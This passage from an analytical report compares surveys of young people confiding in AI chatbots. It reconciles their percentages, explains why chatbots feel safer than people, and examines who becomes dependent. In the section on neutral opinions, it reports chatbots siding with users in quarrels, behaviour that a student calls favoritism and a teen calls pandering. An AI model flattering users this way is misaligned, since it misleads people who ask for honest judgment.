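The categories don't match exactly, but the more emotional the activity, the smaller the proportion of people who do it often. Nearly three-quarters of those who had tried an AI companion were regular users, whom Robb and Mann defined as people who interacted with companions "a few times a month or more". Fewer than half of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice did so at least once a month.

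The RAND sample represents about 43 million young Americans, so the 8 percent who seek mental health advice from a chatbot at least monthly would number about 3.5 million. The 1 percent who do so daily would number nearly half a million, but that estimate is imprecise because it comes from about 11 respondents.

In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a British survey of people aged 18 to 24, four in five respondents had interacted with an AI companion, the highest figure of all. Only about half of them were regular users, or about two in five of all respondents.

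The Rithm Project's clusters describe how people use AI, so its 18 percent is probably closer to a count of habitual users than of people who have ever tried it. If so, that share is more than double RAND's 8 percent for monthly use and close to Common Sense Media's 20 percent. This would make sense if the Rithm team, like Common Sense Media, counted everyday venting and relationship advice, which many people would not call mental health advice.

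### Everyone or users only

When some people don't use AI, those who use it in a particular way make up a larger percentage of users than of everyone. The share of everyone who uses AI that way equals the share of users who do so multiplied by the share of people who are users.

Robb and Mann found that 33 percent of teens who had used AI companions had at some point chosen one over a real person to discuss something important or serious. That is about 250 of the 758 users, or about 24 percent of all 1,060 teens surveyed. Half of these teens had done so only once or twice. The 4 percent of users who did so frequently make up about 3 percent of all teens surveyed.

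The conversion is wrong for a figure that is already a share of everyone surveyed. The same survey's most quoted result is that 31 percent of teens found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. Robb and Mann give the base as all 1,060 respondents, so 31 percent is the share of all teens. Treating it as a share of companion users and multiplying by 72 percent would give about 22 percent, which is too low.

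Klein made this mistake in Education Week on the day the report came out. The headline correctly refers to one-third of teens, but the article attributes the finding to "teens who use AI companions". Klein also writes that they find the companions more satisfying than friends. Only 10 percent of teens did, while another 21 percent rated the two about the same. Klein makes the opposite error with the 18 percent who use companions for advice, describing them as a share of all teens surveyed rather than of users.

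The share among users can't be calculated from the 31 percent, because the teens surveyed included about 300 who had never used an AI companion and could only guess how satisfying one would be. The share among users would be 43 percent if none of those teens gave a favorable answer, and lower if any did.

Common Sense Media's own press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), is more careful and lists findings about teens and findings about companion users separately. But it describes the 80 percent who "prioritize real friendships" as teens overall, while in the report they are the companion users who spend more time with friends than with AI. Only 6 percent of users, or about 4 percent of all teens, spend more time with AI. These figures are hard to reconcile with founder James Steyer's statement in the same release that a generation is "replacing human connection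 with machines".

The survey by Bickham and colleagues, conducted in November and December 2025, included only teens who had already used a chatbot. About 30 percent of the American respondents said they often or almost always used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings, and about the same share said they used them that often to socialize. Pew found that 64 percent of American teens use chatbots, so 30 percent of users would be about 19 percent of all American teens. This is a rough estimate because it combines two different samples.

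Changing the base does not fully reconcile this survey with Pew's, because 19 percent of teens would still be expressing their feelings to a chatbot frequently when only 12 percent had ever received emotional support from one. One possible reason is that Bickham and colleagues' examples included venting and sharing personal concerns, which a teenager can do without looking for support. The respondents may also have been unusually keen on chatbots, since nearly half of the American daily users agreed that they thought of their chatbot "as a real person".

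With the figures on a single base, the surveys compare as follows.

| Source | When | Who | What respondents reported | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 1,458 in US, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | Apr.–May 2025 | 1,060 in US, 13–17 | Use AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
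| Rithm Project | Nov. 2025 | 2,383 in US, 13–24 | Have relationships with AI characters | 15% |
| Rithm Project | Nov. 2025 | 2,383 in US, 13–24 | Use AI for personal and emotional support | 18% |
| McBain and colleagues | Nov. 2025 | 1,009 in US, 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| Bickham and colleagues | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | US chatbot users, 13–17 | Frequently express thoughts and feelings to chatbots | about 19% |
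| Common Sense Media | Mar. 2026 | 1,204 in US, 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Reported Nov. 2026 | Over 16,000 in 16 countries, 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| JED Foundation, in OPB | Reported Oct. 2026 | 5,500 US students, 9–17 | Use chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or in distress | roughly 58–65% |
| Robb and Mann | Apr.–May 2025 | 1,060 in US, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |

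The JED figure is a range because "nearly two-thirds" could refer to all the students or only to the 90 percent who had used a chatbot.

### Whether emotional use is growing

These surveys don't show a reliable trend over time, because their questions differed. Pew's 12 percent in the fall of 2025 and JED's nearly two-thirds a year later are not good evidence that emotional use grew fivefold. Nor do Common Sense Media's surveys show that younger children were giving chatbots up, although 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one in the March 2026 survey and "nearly half" had in the research released that October.

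The best evidence on the trend comes from RAND, whose researchers asked nearly the same question twice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported that 13.1 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had sought such advice. In the later survey, the share was 19.2 percent, an increase of almost half. The article on the later survey dates the first survey to 2024 and describes the increase as growth over one year. But according to the first article, the team carried out that survey in February and March 2025, so the increase took only eight or nine months.

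The six-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since sampling error with about 1,000 people in each survey could produce a difference of three or four points. But the first survey's question was about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", and the second added "stressed", which probably applies to more students on more days. The second sample was also older, with 12- to 14-year-olds making up 20 percent of the weighted total, down from 30 percent. Applying the first survey's age mix to the second survey's results lowers the 19.2 percent to about 18, so age accounts for only about one point of the increase.

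Most of the growth was among minors. Their rate rose from about 8 percent to about 16 percent, while the rate for 18- to 21-year-olds rose only from 22.2 to 24.1 percent. The first survey included just 147 people in the older group, so a larger change among them could have gone unnoticed.

Regular use did not clearly grow. The share of all respondents who sought advice at least monthly was 8.6 percent in the first survey (65.5 percent of users) and 8.2 percent in the second (42.8 percent of a larger group of users). The share who sought it less often rose from about 4.5 to 11 percent, which accounts for the entire increase in users.

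There are two plausible reasons for this. Many young people may have tried asking a chatbot for this kind of advice during 2025 without making a habit of it, at least so far. Or the word "stressed" may have drawn a yes from people who had once asked for help before a test and would have said no to the earlier question. We can't tell from the second survey which explanation is right, and both could be.

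The evidence therefore indicates that more young Americans, especially minors, had tried asking a chatbot for emotional advice by late 2025 than at the start of that year, but not that more of them were doing it regularly. There is no comparable pair of surveys for 2026, when chatbots improved considerably and habits may have changed with them. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its March 2026 survey with new groups of children in later years, which should eventually show how many of those who try asking for emotional advice go on to do it every week.

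## Why a chatbot can feel safer than a person

Self-disclosure means telling someone something personal that they could use to judge or hurt you. According to AccuTrain's headline, teenagers believe this is less risky with AI than with people. When a girl tells a friend about a problem, the friend may think less of her, pass the story on, take a side in a quarrel or get tired of hearing about it. A chatbot removes some of these risks much more completely than others, though it seems to remove them all.

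### What can go wrong when you tell a person

One young woman in the Rithm Project's study first turned to a chatbot because nobody had asked her to Homecoming, the fall dance at American high schools. She asked it, "am I unlovable?", according to KRDO's copy of The 74's article. Asking a classmate would have meant admitting that she had no invitation and that it hurt. The classmate might have pitied her or laughed, and she would have kept seeing them at school. A chatbot isn't part of the school's social life, so she could ask it without risking her standing there.

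Young people also mention judgment in much more ordinary situations. A Black teenage girl told Hopelab's interviewers that she asked chatbots questions about her body because she didn't feel judged. In the Center for Digital Thriving's *CDT Youth Advisory Insights Gen AI Memo* (2025), a student describes taking calculus questions to AI because the teacher treats anyone who asks as stupid. In CNTI's study *Chatbot Experience*, several interviewees in the United States and India liked that a chatbot never judged them, particularly when asking a person the same question might be embarrassing.

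Sometimes the tone of an answer matters more than its content. Will Liem, a researcher who studies LGBTQ+ teenagers, told The Rithm Project about a boy who expected a backlash if he asked his community about being both bisexual and Muslim. He tried Reddit, where the replies were harsh, and then ChatGPT, which gave him basically the same answers more gently. Liem thinks the gentler delivery helped the boy accept a difficult reality.

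The second risk is that other people will find out. The girl who told Lee that nobody dances at prom said students now look cute, take a picture for Instagram, eat and leave. Twenty friends who see a boy dance badly will probably forget it, but a video can reach the whole school. The comparison with confiding in a chatbot is imperfect, because a chatbot conversation also leaves a record, but it doesn't have an audience of classmates.

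Many young people seem to feel safer confiding in a chatbot because they are more afraid of people they know than of a company, whether or not that is wise. A young woman told Hopelab that she felt comfortable telling AI anything because it isn't a person who could use her "business" against her. Another participant pointed out that you can delete a ChatGPT log. Dutch communication researcher Margot van der Goot told the broadcaster EO that most users know chatbots keep the intimate things they type, but that privacy is too abstract a concern to stop them.

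A third young person in Lee's account had a huge fight with her best friend and didn't want to tell anyone else, in case they took sides. Her worry was sensible, because one conversation about a fight can split a small group of friends, and the split can outlast the fight. A chatbot has no contact with the other friends and can't shun any of them, so in this case confiding in one removes that risk.

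Other young people want a neutral opinion from a chatbot on who is right. One woman told Hopelab that the people around her might be biased in her favor, so she asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong. Liem describes a girl who, in her first relationship with another girl, asked her friends how to be a better partner. They told her she was doing everything right, so she went to ChatGPT for criticism.

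A chatbot can keep a quarrel from spreading, but it is a poor judge of the quarrel if it simply agrees with the person typing. Hu Yue, a Chinese student, gave an AI the details of a quarrel with her boyfriend and asked for an objective analysis. It took her side, and she concluded that its objectivity was really favoritism. A teenage girl in the Hopelab interviews had noticed the same thing and called it pandering.

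The last risk of confiding in a friend is damage to the friendship. One of Hopelab's participants had been telling a friend about trouble with a partner until the friend went through a breakup and no longer wanted to hear about conflicts. The participant switched to a chatbot "out of respect". Asking for the same reassurance repeatedly can also strain a friendship. According to OPB, Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. A friend might have tired of these questions, but ChatGPT will keep answering them, and Sharda doesn't have to return the favor.

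But confiding in a friend can also bring the two closer, and people who confide in a chatbot instead lose that chance as well as avoiding the risk. Fisher argues that people build reciprocity by burdening one another. Hopelab cites research suggesting that talking through problems, even sad ones, with friends helps a friendship more than it harms it. If that is right, many young people overestimate the risk. Unlike the friend who had just been through a breakup, most friends haven't asked for a break.

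### How many young people feel this way

Several pollsters have asked young people to compare chatbots with the people in their lives. Their questions differ, and none used the words "less risky", but the answers give a rough idea of how common the feeling is.

The best-known American figure is the Knight-Ipsos finding that 48 percent of high-school-aged chatbot users felt freer speaking to a chatbot. Werdmuller adds that this was especially common among those from low-income backgrounds. The survey was about free speech, so some of these students may have been thinking of unpopular political opinions rather than personal problems.

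Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026) also groups chatbots with home as private spaces where young people feel freest. They feel least free in classrooms and workplaces. Home includes other people, so feeling free with a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean feeling unsafe with people in general.

In Knight's companion survey of 1,051 Americans aged 18 to 29, the top reason for holding back opinions was to keep them private, according to Knight Foundation's *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026). About one in four feared consequences such as being "canceled" by classmates, professors or colleagues, and nearly two-thirds had never faced repercussions for expressing their views. These respondents are older than the high school students, but their answers suggest that people often keep quiet for reasons other than fear.

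Young Life, a Christian youth ministry, surveyed more than 7,100 teenagers and young adults in 11 countries. Christian Today's *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds* reports that 35 percent used an AI companion, and that 60 percent of those users felt more comfortable sharing their problems with AI than with friends and family. Seventy-three percent of young people said confidentiality was the most important factor in trusting an adult, which fits a fear that others will repeat what they say.

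In the Netherlands, the television program EenVandaag surveyed about 1,100 members of its opinion panel aged 16 to 34. NL Times' *Quarter of young Dutch AI-users share more with chatbot than friends, family* (2026) reports that 23 percent sometimes shared more intimate details with a chatbot than with their loved ones. One of them had used ChatGPT as a talking diary after a breakup, to avoid burdening anyone. The surveyed age range is mostly adult, so the figure doesn't describe teenagers specifically.

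The lowest figure comes from England, where the youth charity OnSide surveyed people aged 11 to 18. Harrison Dupré writes in *A Startling Proportion of Teens Now Prefer Talking to AI* that nearly 20 percent of English teens turn to chatbots because it is easier than talking to a real person. That is probably a percentage of the teens who had used a chatbot for advice, support or company, rather than of everyone surveyed. Only 39 percent had used one this way, so the more than half who gave speed as a reason can't be more than half of all the teens. If the nearly 20 percent is also a share of that smaller group, about 7 percent of everyone surveyed turned to chatbots because it was easier.

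The other figures also shrink when non-users are included.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share of users | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight-Ipsos, US high-school ages | Feel freer speaking to a chatbot than to people in their lives | 48% | about 31% |
| Young Life, 11 countries | More comfortable sharing problems with AI than with friends and family | 60% | 21% |
| EenVandaag, Netherlands, 16–34 | Sometimes share more intimate details with a chatbot than with loved ones | 23% | about 20% |
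| OnSide, England, 11–18 | Turn to a chatbot because it is easier than talking to a person | probably 19% | probably about 7% |

The Knight-Ipsos figure in the last column assumes that 64 percent of these students use chatbots, the share Pew found among American teens. The Dutch figure assumes that the 23 percent is a share of AI users, who made up 86 percent of the panel.

Across these surveys, between 7 and 31 percent of all the young people surveyed find a chatbot easier to open up to in some respect. That is a minority in every survey, but enough to matter.

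### Safer than whom?

Long before ChatGPT existed, psychologists had evidence that people will tell a machine things they would hide from a person. In 1995, American researchers asked teenage boys about sex, drugs and violence. Some filled in a paper questionnaire, while others listened to the questions on headphones and answered on a laptop. Charles Turner and colleagues wrote in Science in 1998 that 5.5 percent of the boys using the computer reported sexual contact with another male, compared with 1.5 percent of those using paper. Neither group had to answer an interviewer aloud. The computer probably helped because an answer disappeared from the screen, while someone else could read a completed page.

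A later experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, *It's Only a Computer* (2014), isolated the fear of judgment more directly. Adults went through a health interview with an animated character on a screen, after some were told that a person was controlling it and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated reported being less afraid of disclosing things and trying less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. Since everyone saw the same kind of character, the difference came from believing that no person was behind it.

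People may also get some of the usual relief of talking when they think the listener is a machine. In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had participants chat about their feelings or about facts with a partner described as either a person or a chatbot. The partner was always a person. Talking about feelings helped participants about equally whether they thought the partner was a person or a chatbot.

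These experiments are older than today's chatbots, and the effect could now be weaker. The boys in 1995 were answering a research survey, but a ChatGPT user often has an account and a history of past conversations. In the EenVandaag survey, 48 percent disliked that chatbots remember what users tell them. Chatbots also sound much more human now, and the Lucas experiment suggests that people hold back more when they think a person is involved. On the other hand, the young woman who told Hopelab that AI can't use her secrets because it isn't a person was reasoning as those participants seem to have done. The effect probably still exists, but its size for a 15-year-old using a current chatbot could be quite different.

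The experiments also compared a machine with a stranger or a sheet of paper, but a teenager with a problem usually chooses between a chatbot and someone they know. Early in 2026, Ipsos BVA asked 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland how easy it was to discuss mental health and personal issues with various listeners, including chatbots and people they knew. France's privacy regulator and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned the survey, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported the results.

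| Listener | Share who found it easy |
|---|---|
| Friends | 68% |
| Parents | 61% |
| A chatbot | 51% |
| Healthcare professionals | 49% |
| Psychologists | 37% |

This is the best available test of the belief in the headline, because the same people rated every listener. They found friends and parents easier to talk to than a chatbot. The chatbot scored 17 points lower than friends, which is far too large a gap in a sample of this size for the two figures to be "comparable", as The Next Web's *Half of young Europeans turn to AI to talk about intimate matters* calls them. The chatbot scored 14 points higher than psychologists and about the same as healthcare professionals.

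That pattern is consistent with the experiments. A machine has its clearest advantage over a stranger with professional authority, and a much smaller one over a friend. So "less risky than opening up to people" fairly describes talking to a chatbot if the people are psychologists, but on average it's wrong about friends.

An average can obscure what many individuals keep secret. A boy may talk easily to his friends about nearly everything except the one thing that frightens him. In a YouGov poll reported in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026), 13 percent of American adults had shared a secret or problem with a chatbot that they had told no human, though they may have plenty of people to talk to about other things.

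### Convenience or safety?

The simplest rival explanation is that chatbots are convenient. In the OnSide survey, more than half of the teens gave speed as a reason, while 19 percent said chatbots were easier than people and 13 percent liked the anonymity. A survey published in July 2026 by the newspaper China Youth Daily, with 1,078 valid questionnaires mostly from university students, seems at first to support the same conclusion. *AI进入大学生社交圈* (刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026), the newspaper's report on the survey, lists the reasons respondents gave for confiding in AI.

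| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| It is always online, even in the middle of the night | 52.73% |
| Too embarrassed to tell friends some private things | 45.61% |
| It won't judge me, which feels safer and carries no social burden | 40.14% |
| Don't want to pass on negative feelings or trouble other people | 34.92% |
| It listens patiently and doesn't interrupt | 28.27% |
| Curious what it will say | 16.39% |
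| No suitable friend to confide in | 16.15% |

The third reason matches AccuTrain's headline more closely than anything in the published accounts of the Rithm survey. About 40 percent chose it, though they were Chinese students, not American teens. It's unclear whether the percentages exclude people who had never chatted with AI, but they were only 2 percent of the sample, so excluding them would barely change the figures.

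Constant availability was the most popular single reason, chosen by 53 percent. But the questionnaire offered one option for availability and split the social risks among embarrassment, judgment and troubling other people. Respondents could choose several reasons, and the percentages add up to about 234, or more than two reasons per person. At least 46 percent chose a social reason, and the true share is probably well above that. It would be below 53 percent only if almost everyone who mentioned judgment or troubling others also mentioned embarrassment. The way pollsters divide up the options can make convenience look more or less important than safety.

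Convenience and safety are also hard to separate. A Black young woman told Hopelab that at about four in the morning, when friends are asleep, she had asked a chatbot how to manage stress. Waking a friend at that hour is a lot to ask, so using a chatbot is partly a way to avoid being a burden. Another woman said she went to ChatGPT first because she didn't want to wait two or three days for a call or text back. Her reason was mainly speed, but three days of silence from a friend can also feel like rejection.

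Some young people turn to chatbots because they want better advice than they are getting. A teenage soccer player in the Hopelab interviews asked AI how to calm down before a stressful game, because his father kept telling him to focus. A girl said her parents offered quick fixes, while ChatGPT went into depth. A young adult who was estranged from their family used chatbots for the kind of advice an adult would normally give. These young people might have been just as happy with advice from a good coach or an aunt.

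Hopelab lists six reasons, but only two, avoiding judgment and avoiding burdening others, are clearly about the risks of telling someone. The other four are feeling understood, constant availability, a neutral opinion and concrete advice. The team deliberately recruited many LGBTQ+ young people and young people of color for its small sample, and they may have more reason than most to expect judgment or misunderstanding. One Black woman, for example, talked to ChatGPT about racial slights she had experienced because she felt her white best friend wouldn't understand them.

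### Freer speech is not trust

In the OnSide survey, 19 percent found chatbots easier to talk to than people, but only 6 percent said they trusted AI more than humans. Hu Yue, the student who caught an AI taking her side, still enjoys talking to it. When she wanted to give up studying for her graduate entrance exam, her boyfriend lectured her, while the AI cheered her up. She compares these chats to a colorful bubble where she can rest briefly before going back to real life.

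Lin Yuhang, a student whose name the newspaper changed, says he uses only about 30 percent of what AI suggests for dealing with other people, because its phrases would sound odd coming from him. Of the Chinese respondents who asked AI about social problems, 16 percent said it solved them effectively. The largest group, 42 percent, found its advice somewhat helpful but only a limited match for real life.

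Young people can find a chatbot easier to talk to and still prefer people. In the Young Life survey, 64 percent of young people preferred to communicate with their friends face to face, up 10 points since 2023, even though more than a third used an AI companion. One Hopelab participant thought ChatGPT was more thorough than people but that people were far better at warmth and closeness, because sometimes what matters is "being close to somebody for half an hour".

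Liem heard much the same from the LGBTQ+ teenagers he works with. They told him they turned to AI when a friend, parent or therapist seemed unavailable, and one blamed the lack of healthcare. Liem says they all wished for a person they could trust and feel safe with, and none asked for an app or other technology.

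## Who comes to depend on AI

Lee told the UCLA Center for the Developing Adolescent panel that young people's dependence on AI had less to do with how many connections they had than with whether they felt able to be vulnerable with anyone. The Rithm Project's researchers had expected to find the most dependence among the most isolated. Rajesh goes further in KRDO's copy of The 74's article, saying that the number of friends, a busy schedule, family nearby and even loneliness "barely predict" dependent use. He says the predictors are feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be one's real self, and feeling that one has no one to turn to.

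If he is right, a school counselor who looks for students eating lunch alone will miss many who are at risk, such as a popular girl who never tells her friends when something is wrong. His claim holds up fairly well on friends but less well on loneliness.

### What counts as dependence

Lee uses "displacement" for turning to AI before people and "addiction" for the urge to use it more and more. Both are among the risky habits in the questionnaire, though the answers are self-reports, not a diagnosis. The team also counted emotional attachment to AI. These habits don't always occur together. For example, a boy might ask ChatGPT first whenever he is upset but feel no urge to use it more.

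Common Sense Media used a different measure of dependence in its survey of children aged 9 to 17. Zimmermann reports in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* that many of the children who used AI daily said going without it would be hard. A student who can't finish an essay without Gemini might well count as dependent by this measure, but probably not by the Rithm Project's.

When Rajesh says that a feeling "predicts" dependence, he means that people who report the feeling also tend to report habits of dependence. Statisticians use the word for any such association, even when both answers come from the same questionnaire. Neither Rajesh nor Lee gives a figure for the strength of any association, so we know roughly how the predictors rank but not how much they differ in strength.

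The association between having no one to turn to and "dependence" is also partly built in. Someone who has no one to turn to and uses AI when upset will, almost by definition, go to AI before people. The two would therefore be associated even if having no one to turn to never made anyone more attached to a chatbot. The questions about urges and attachment are a fairer test because they don't have this problem.

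### Social and Private Processors

The best evidence for the claim is the two descriptions of people who use AI for emotional support. The table combines what The 74's writer, Fisher and Spark & Stitch Institute report about these people.

| | Social Processors | Private Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to work through emotions | Yes | Yes |
| Say they have lots of friends | Yes | Yes |
| Always have someone to turn to | More than half | 7% |
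| Turn to AI more than people when upset | Rarely or never | Likely to |
| Feel an urge to use AI more and more | Less often | More than twice as likely |

Both groups say they have lots of friends, so a lack of friends can't easily explain why one group is more drawn to AI. Fisher's description of Private Processors as "far less connected offline" seems to contradict this, but she is probably referring to whether they have someone to turn to.

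Lee told a story on the panel that isn't about AI but shows how someone can have plenty of friends and nobody to confide in. A high school girl might have listed everyone in her group chat as a friend on a questionnaire. The next week, she argued with a friend and the chat went silent. She knew the others were still talking in a new chat without her. Then she saw a picture on Instagram of all of them together, captioned "real ones only".

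Seven percent of Private Processors said they always have someone to turn to, but many of the others may often have someone. The gap between the two groups is still more than 40 points, which is far too large to be due to chance in groups of about 200 people.

The urge to use AI more is the most informative difference, because Private Processors are defined by their preference for AI over people. But the urge has at least two possible explanations. Private Processors may feel it because they have no one else, or because they already take more of their problems to AI and doing so makes them want to use it more. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare people who use AI for support equally often but differ in whether they have someone to turn to.

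### Loneliness by another name

Rajesh puts the feeling of having no one to turn to among the strong predictors and loneliness among the weak ones, although many psychologists would treat the first as a sign of the second. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire psychologists have used in various versions since 1978, includes an item about feeling that there is no one you can turn to.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. The Rithm team appears to have asked respondents directly how often they felt lonely. Some people don't like to describe themselves as lonely, though a teenager who wouldn't use the word might still admit that she has nobody to call. The UCLA scale avoids the word for this reason.

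The method of analysis could also push loneliness down the list. Analysts often test several predictors together to see what each one adds to the others. With two predictors, the weight for loneliness is

(r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ is the correlation between loneliness and dependence, r₂ is the correlation between feeling like a burden and dependence, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two feelings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. Loneliness then gets a weight of about 0.02, and feeling like a burden gets about 0.39. An analyst could truthfully report that loneliness barely predicts dependence once burden is in the model, although lonely people in this example are clearly more dependent than others. Lee and Rajesh don't say whether the team tested the predictors separately or together.

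The Gallup survey that Gault covered in November 2026 found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Using AI as a friend isn't the same as depending on it, so this doesn't refute Rajesh, but it makes it seem less likely that loneliness and dependence are entirely unrelated. The survey also found that young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, which fits the Rithm Project's view that the quality of relationships matters more than their number. According to Spark & Stitch Institute, the biggest protective factor against high-risk use in the Rithm survey was having authentic relationships that make a young person feel they matter.

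### What income adds

The Rithm Project's figures on income, as KRDO's copy of the article gives them, complicate the picture further.

| | Low-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|
| Feel lonely often or all the time | 21% | 6% |
| Feel like a burden to others | 57% | 42% |
| Feel a strong sense of belonging at school | 34% | 62% |

Low-income youth feel like a burden more often than others do. Based on that alone, we would expect more of them to depend on AI, but they are only a third as likely as others to engage with it. If only people who use AI become dependent on it, low-income users would have to become dependent at three times the usual rate for the group to match everyone else. Many chatbots have free versions, so the obstacle may be not knowing how to use them, as with the AI Non-Participants, as much as a lack of money.

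This pattern may also have hidden a link between loneliness and dependence, if the team included non-users in its analysis. Suppose 20 percent of lonely AI users are dependent, compared with 12 percent of other users. Suppose also that 45 percent of lonely young people rarely or never use AI, compared with 25 percent of the rest, and that none of these non-users are dependent. Then 11 percent of all lonely young people (0.55 × 20) and 9 percent of the others (0.75 × 12) would be dependent, a gap of 2 points compared with 8 among users alone.

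Loneliness could look like a poor predictor even if lonely users were at considerable risk, because it is concentrated among low-income youth, who mostly don't use AI. They are 3.5 times as likely as high-income youth to be lonely. The link with feeling like a burden could be weakened in the same way, but probably less, because low-income youth are only about 1.4 times as likely to feel this.

### Burdened but not dependent

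Even in high-income households, at least two in five young people feel like a burden, and there is no sign that nearly that many depend on AI. Feeling like a burden may raise the risk of dependence, but most young people who feel this way evidently handle their problems in other ways.

The Brave Faces feel like a burden more than Intentional Connectors do, but they use AI in the same practical way. They may keep their troubles to themselves, as their name suggests.

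LGBTQ+ respondents are harder to explain with the theory. Groos writes in The Rithm Project's newsletter that they were more likely than others to be anxious, feel like a burden and feel that they had no one to turn to. By Rajesh's account, they should be among the most dependent, but they had the lowest rates of nearly every high-risk habit the team measured, including dependence, replacing people with AI and emotional reliance. The exception was hiding their AI use, which was more common among them.

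LGBTQ+ respondents have a lower rate of dependence partly because so many of them avoid AI on principle. If 34 percent of LGBTQ+ respondents and 13.5 percent of others are Conscious Abstainers, no abstainers become dependent, and non-abstainers in both groups are equally likely to, the LGBTQ+ rate would be about 24 percent lower than the rate for others (0.66 ÷ 0.865 = 0.76). Abstention could account for a gap of that size, but a larger one would need another explanation.

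Liem suggests that queer teenagers learn early to ask who a system benefits and who it hurts, and then ask the same about AI. They also have an alternative in social media. Most of the young people he works with name it as one of their most important resources for questions about identity, because they can see other people like themselves there, which a chatbot can't offer.

The link between feeling like a burden and depending on AI may still hold for individuals. LGBTQ+ respondents who feel like a burden, for example, may be more dependent than those who don't. But a young person's opinion of AI clearly matters too, and it may matter more than their feelings about other people.

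### Surgo Health's "superusers"

Surgo Health's survey of 1,340 young people ran in October and November 2025, at almost the same time as the Rithm Project's. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) lists its segments in order of increasing AI use.

| Segment | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Never used AI | 21% |
| Don't know what AI tools are | 1% |
| Low-Use Anxious Skeptics | 10% |
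| Thriving Light-Touch Pragmatists | 32% |
| Worried Strivers | 7% |
| Emotionally Entangled Superusers | 9% |
| High-Hope, High-Use Skill-Builders | 10% |
| Curious Low-Concern Learners | 10% |

The group closest to the Rithm Project's dependent users is the Emotionally Entangled Superusers, who turn to AI for connection and coping when support from people falls short. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes them as 9 percent of young people who use AI. But the shares add up to 100 percent only when they include non-users, so the 9 percent must be a share of everyone surveyed, or about 12 percent of AI users (9 ÷ 78). The group has around 120 people, so any percentage within it could be off by 9 points.

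Despite their name, the superusers don't use AI the most. The two groups of enthusiastic learners come after them in the list. Surgo's researchers conclude that how often people use AI is a poor guide to their risk or benefit, and the Rithm Project's comparison of Social and Private Processors also suggests this.

Young people who reported bullying were 3.6 times as likely as others to be superusers. MindSite News reports that the heaviest users include young people who have experienced violence at home or whose parents put them down. Young people who faced discrimination, money trouble or a lack of family or community support also relied more on AI for emotional or social support.

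Even at a ratio of 3.6, most bullied children are not superusers. If a quarter of respondents had been bullied, for example, about 20 percent of those bullied would be superusers, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the rest.

A British survey gives some independent support for the finding on violence. The Youth Endowment Fund surveyed nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, and 53 percent had used online mental health support in the past year. Among those affected by serious violence, as victims or perpetrators, around nine in ten had gone online for advice or support. Online support includes much more than chatbots, so the survey links violence to seeking help online but doesn't establish a link to dependence on AI.

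Surgo's findings on LGBTQ+ youth match the Rithm Project's. Vilcarino (2026), in *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning*, reports that 47 percent of LGBTQ+ respondents had never used AI or were Low-Use Anxious Skeptics, compared with 31 percent of all respondents. The two teams' findings on young people's worry about burdening others also agree. Many of the young people in Surgo's survey who used AI while struggling with their mental health said it felt easier than talking to people and helped them avoid burdening anyone.

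The two surveys had conflicting results on income. Low-income respondents in the Rithm survey were much less likely than others to use AI. In Surgo's survey, young people from families on government assistance were more likely to be High-Hope, High-Use Skill-Builders, and 12 percent of those in financial difficulty were superusers. The 12 percent figure isn't strong evidence, since its difference from the comparison figure of 9 percent could be chance unless more than about 450 respondents were in difficulty. Still, neither Surgo result fits well with the idea that poor young people mostly stay away from AI. The surveys may conflict partly because the teams defined hardship differently.

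The teams also emphasize different kinds of predictors. The Rithm Project's are feelings, while most of Surgo's are circumstances. These could easily be two stages of the same process. A boy whose father belittles him when he cries will probably learn to hide that he's upset, and would then tell a surveyor that he can't be himself. An analyst who put both the father's behavior and the boy's feeling into one model might find that the feeling predicts AI use and the behavior barely does, even though the behavior came first.

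Some young people rely on AI for more practical reasons. Shums Alikhan, who led Surgo's study, told Hepburn in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that a third of the young people who took mental health concerns to AI used it as a substitute for care. They were two and a half times more likely than those who used it alongside care to say they hadn't known professional help was possible. Cost, insurance and transportation were other barriers. Someone facing these barriers may not feel like a burden, and might stop relying on ChatGPT after finding out their school has a counselor.

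### Which comes first

Lee told the panel that feeling unable to be vulnerable "really led to" attachment and displacement. A single survey can't support that causal claim. The 24-year-old man in the Rithm study does describe events in that order, saying he went back to AI when he realized that "people got tired of me complaining about the same thing". But he had used AI before his break, so his earlier use could have affected how he dealt with people.

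Elle Liemandt, a 17-year-old who built a relationship-advice app, said on the same panel that venting to an AI doesn't teach anyone to be vulnerable with a human being, who might think differently of them afterward. If so, relying on a chatbot could come first and make someone feel like more of a burden. A third factor, such as depression, could also produce both. Depression often makes people feel that they are a burden, and it may also make a chatbot more appealing.

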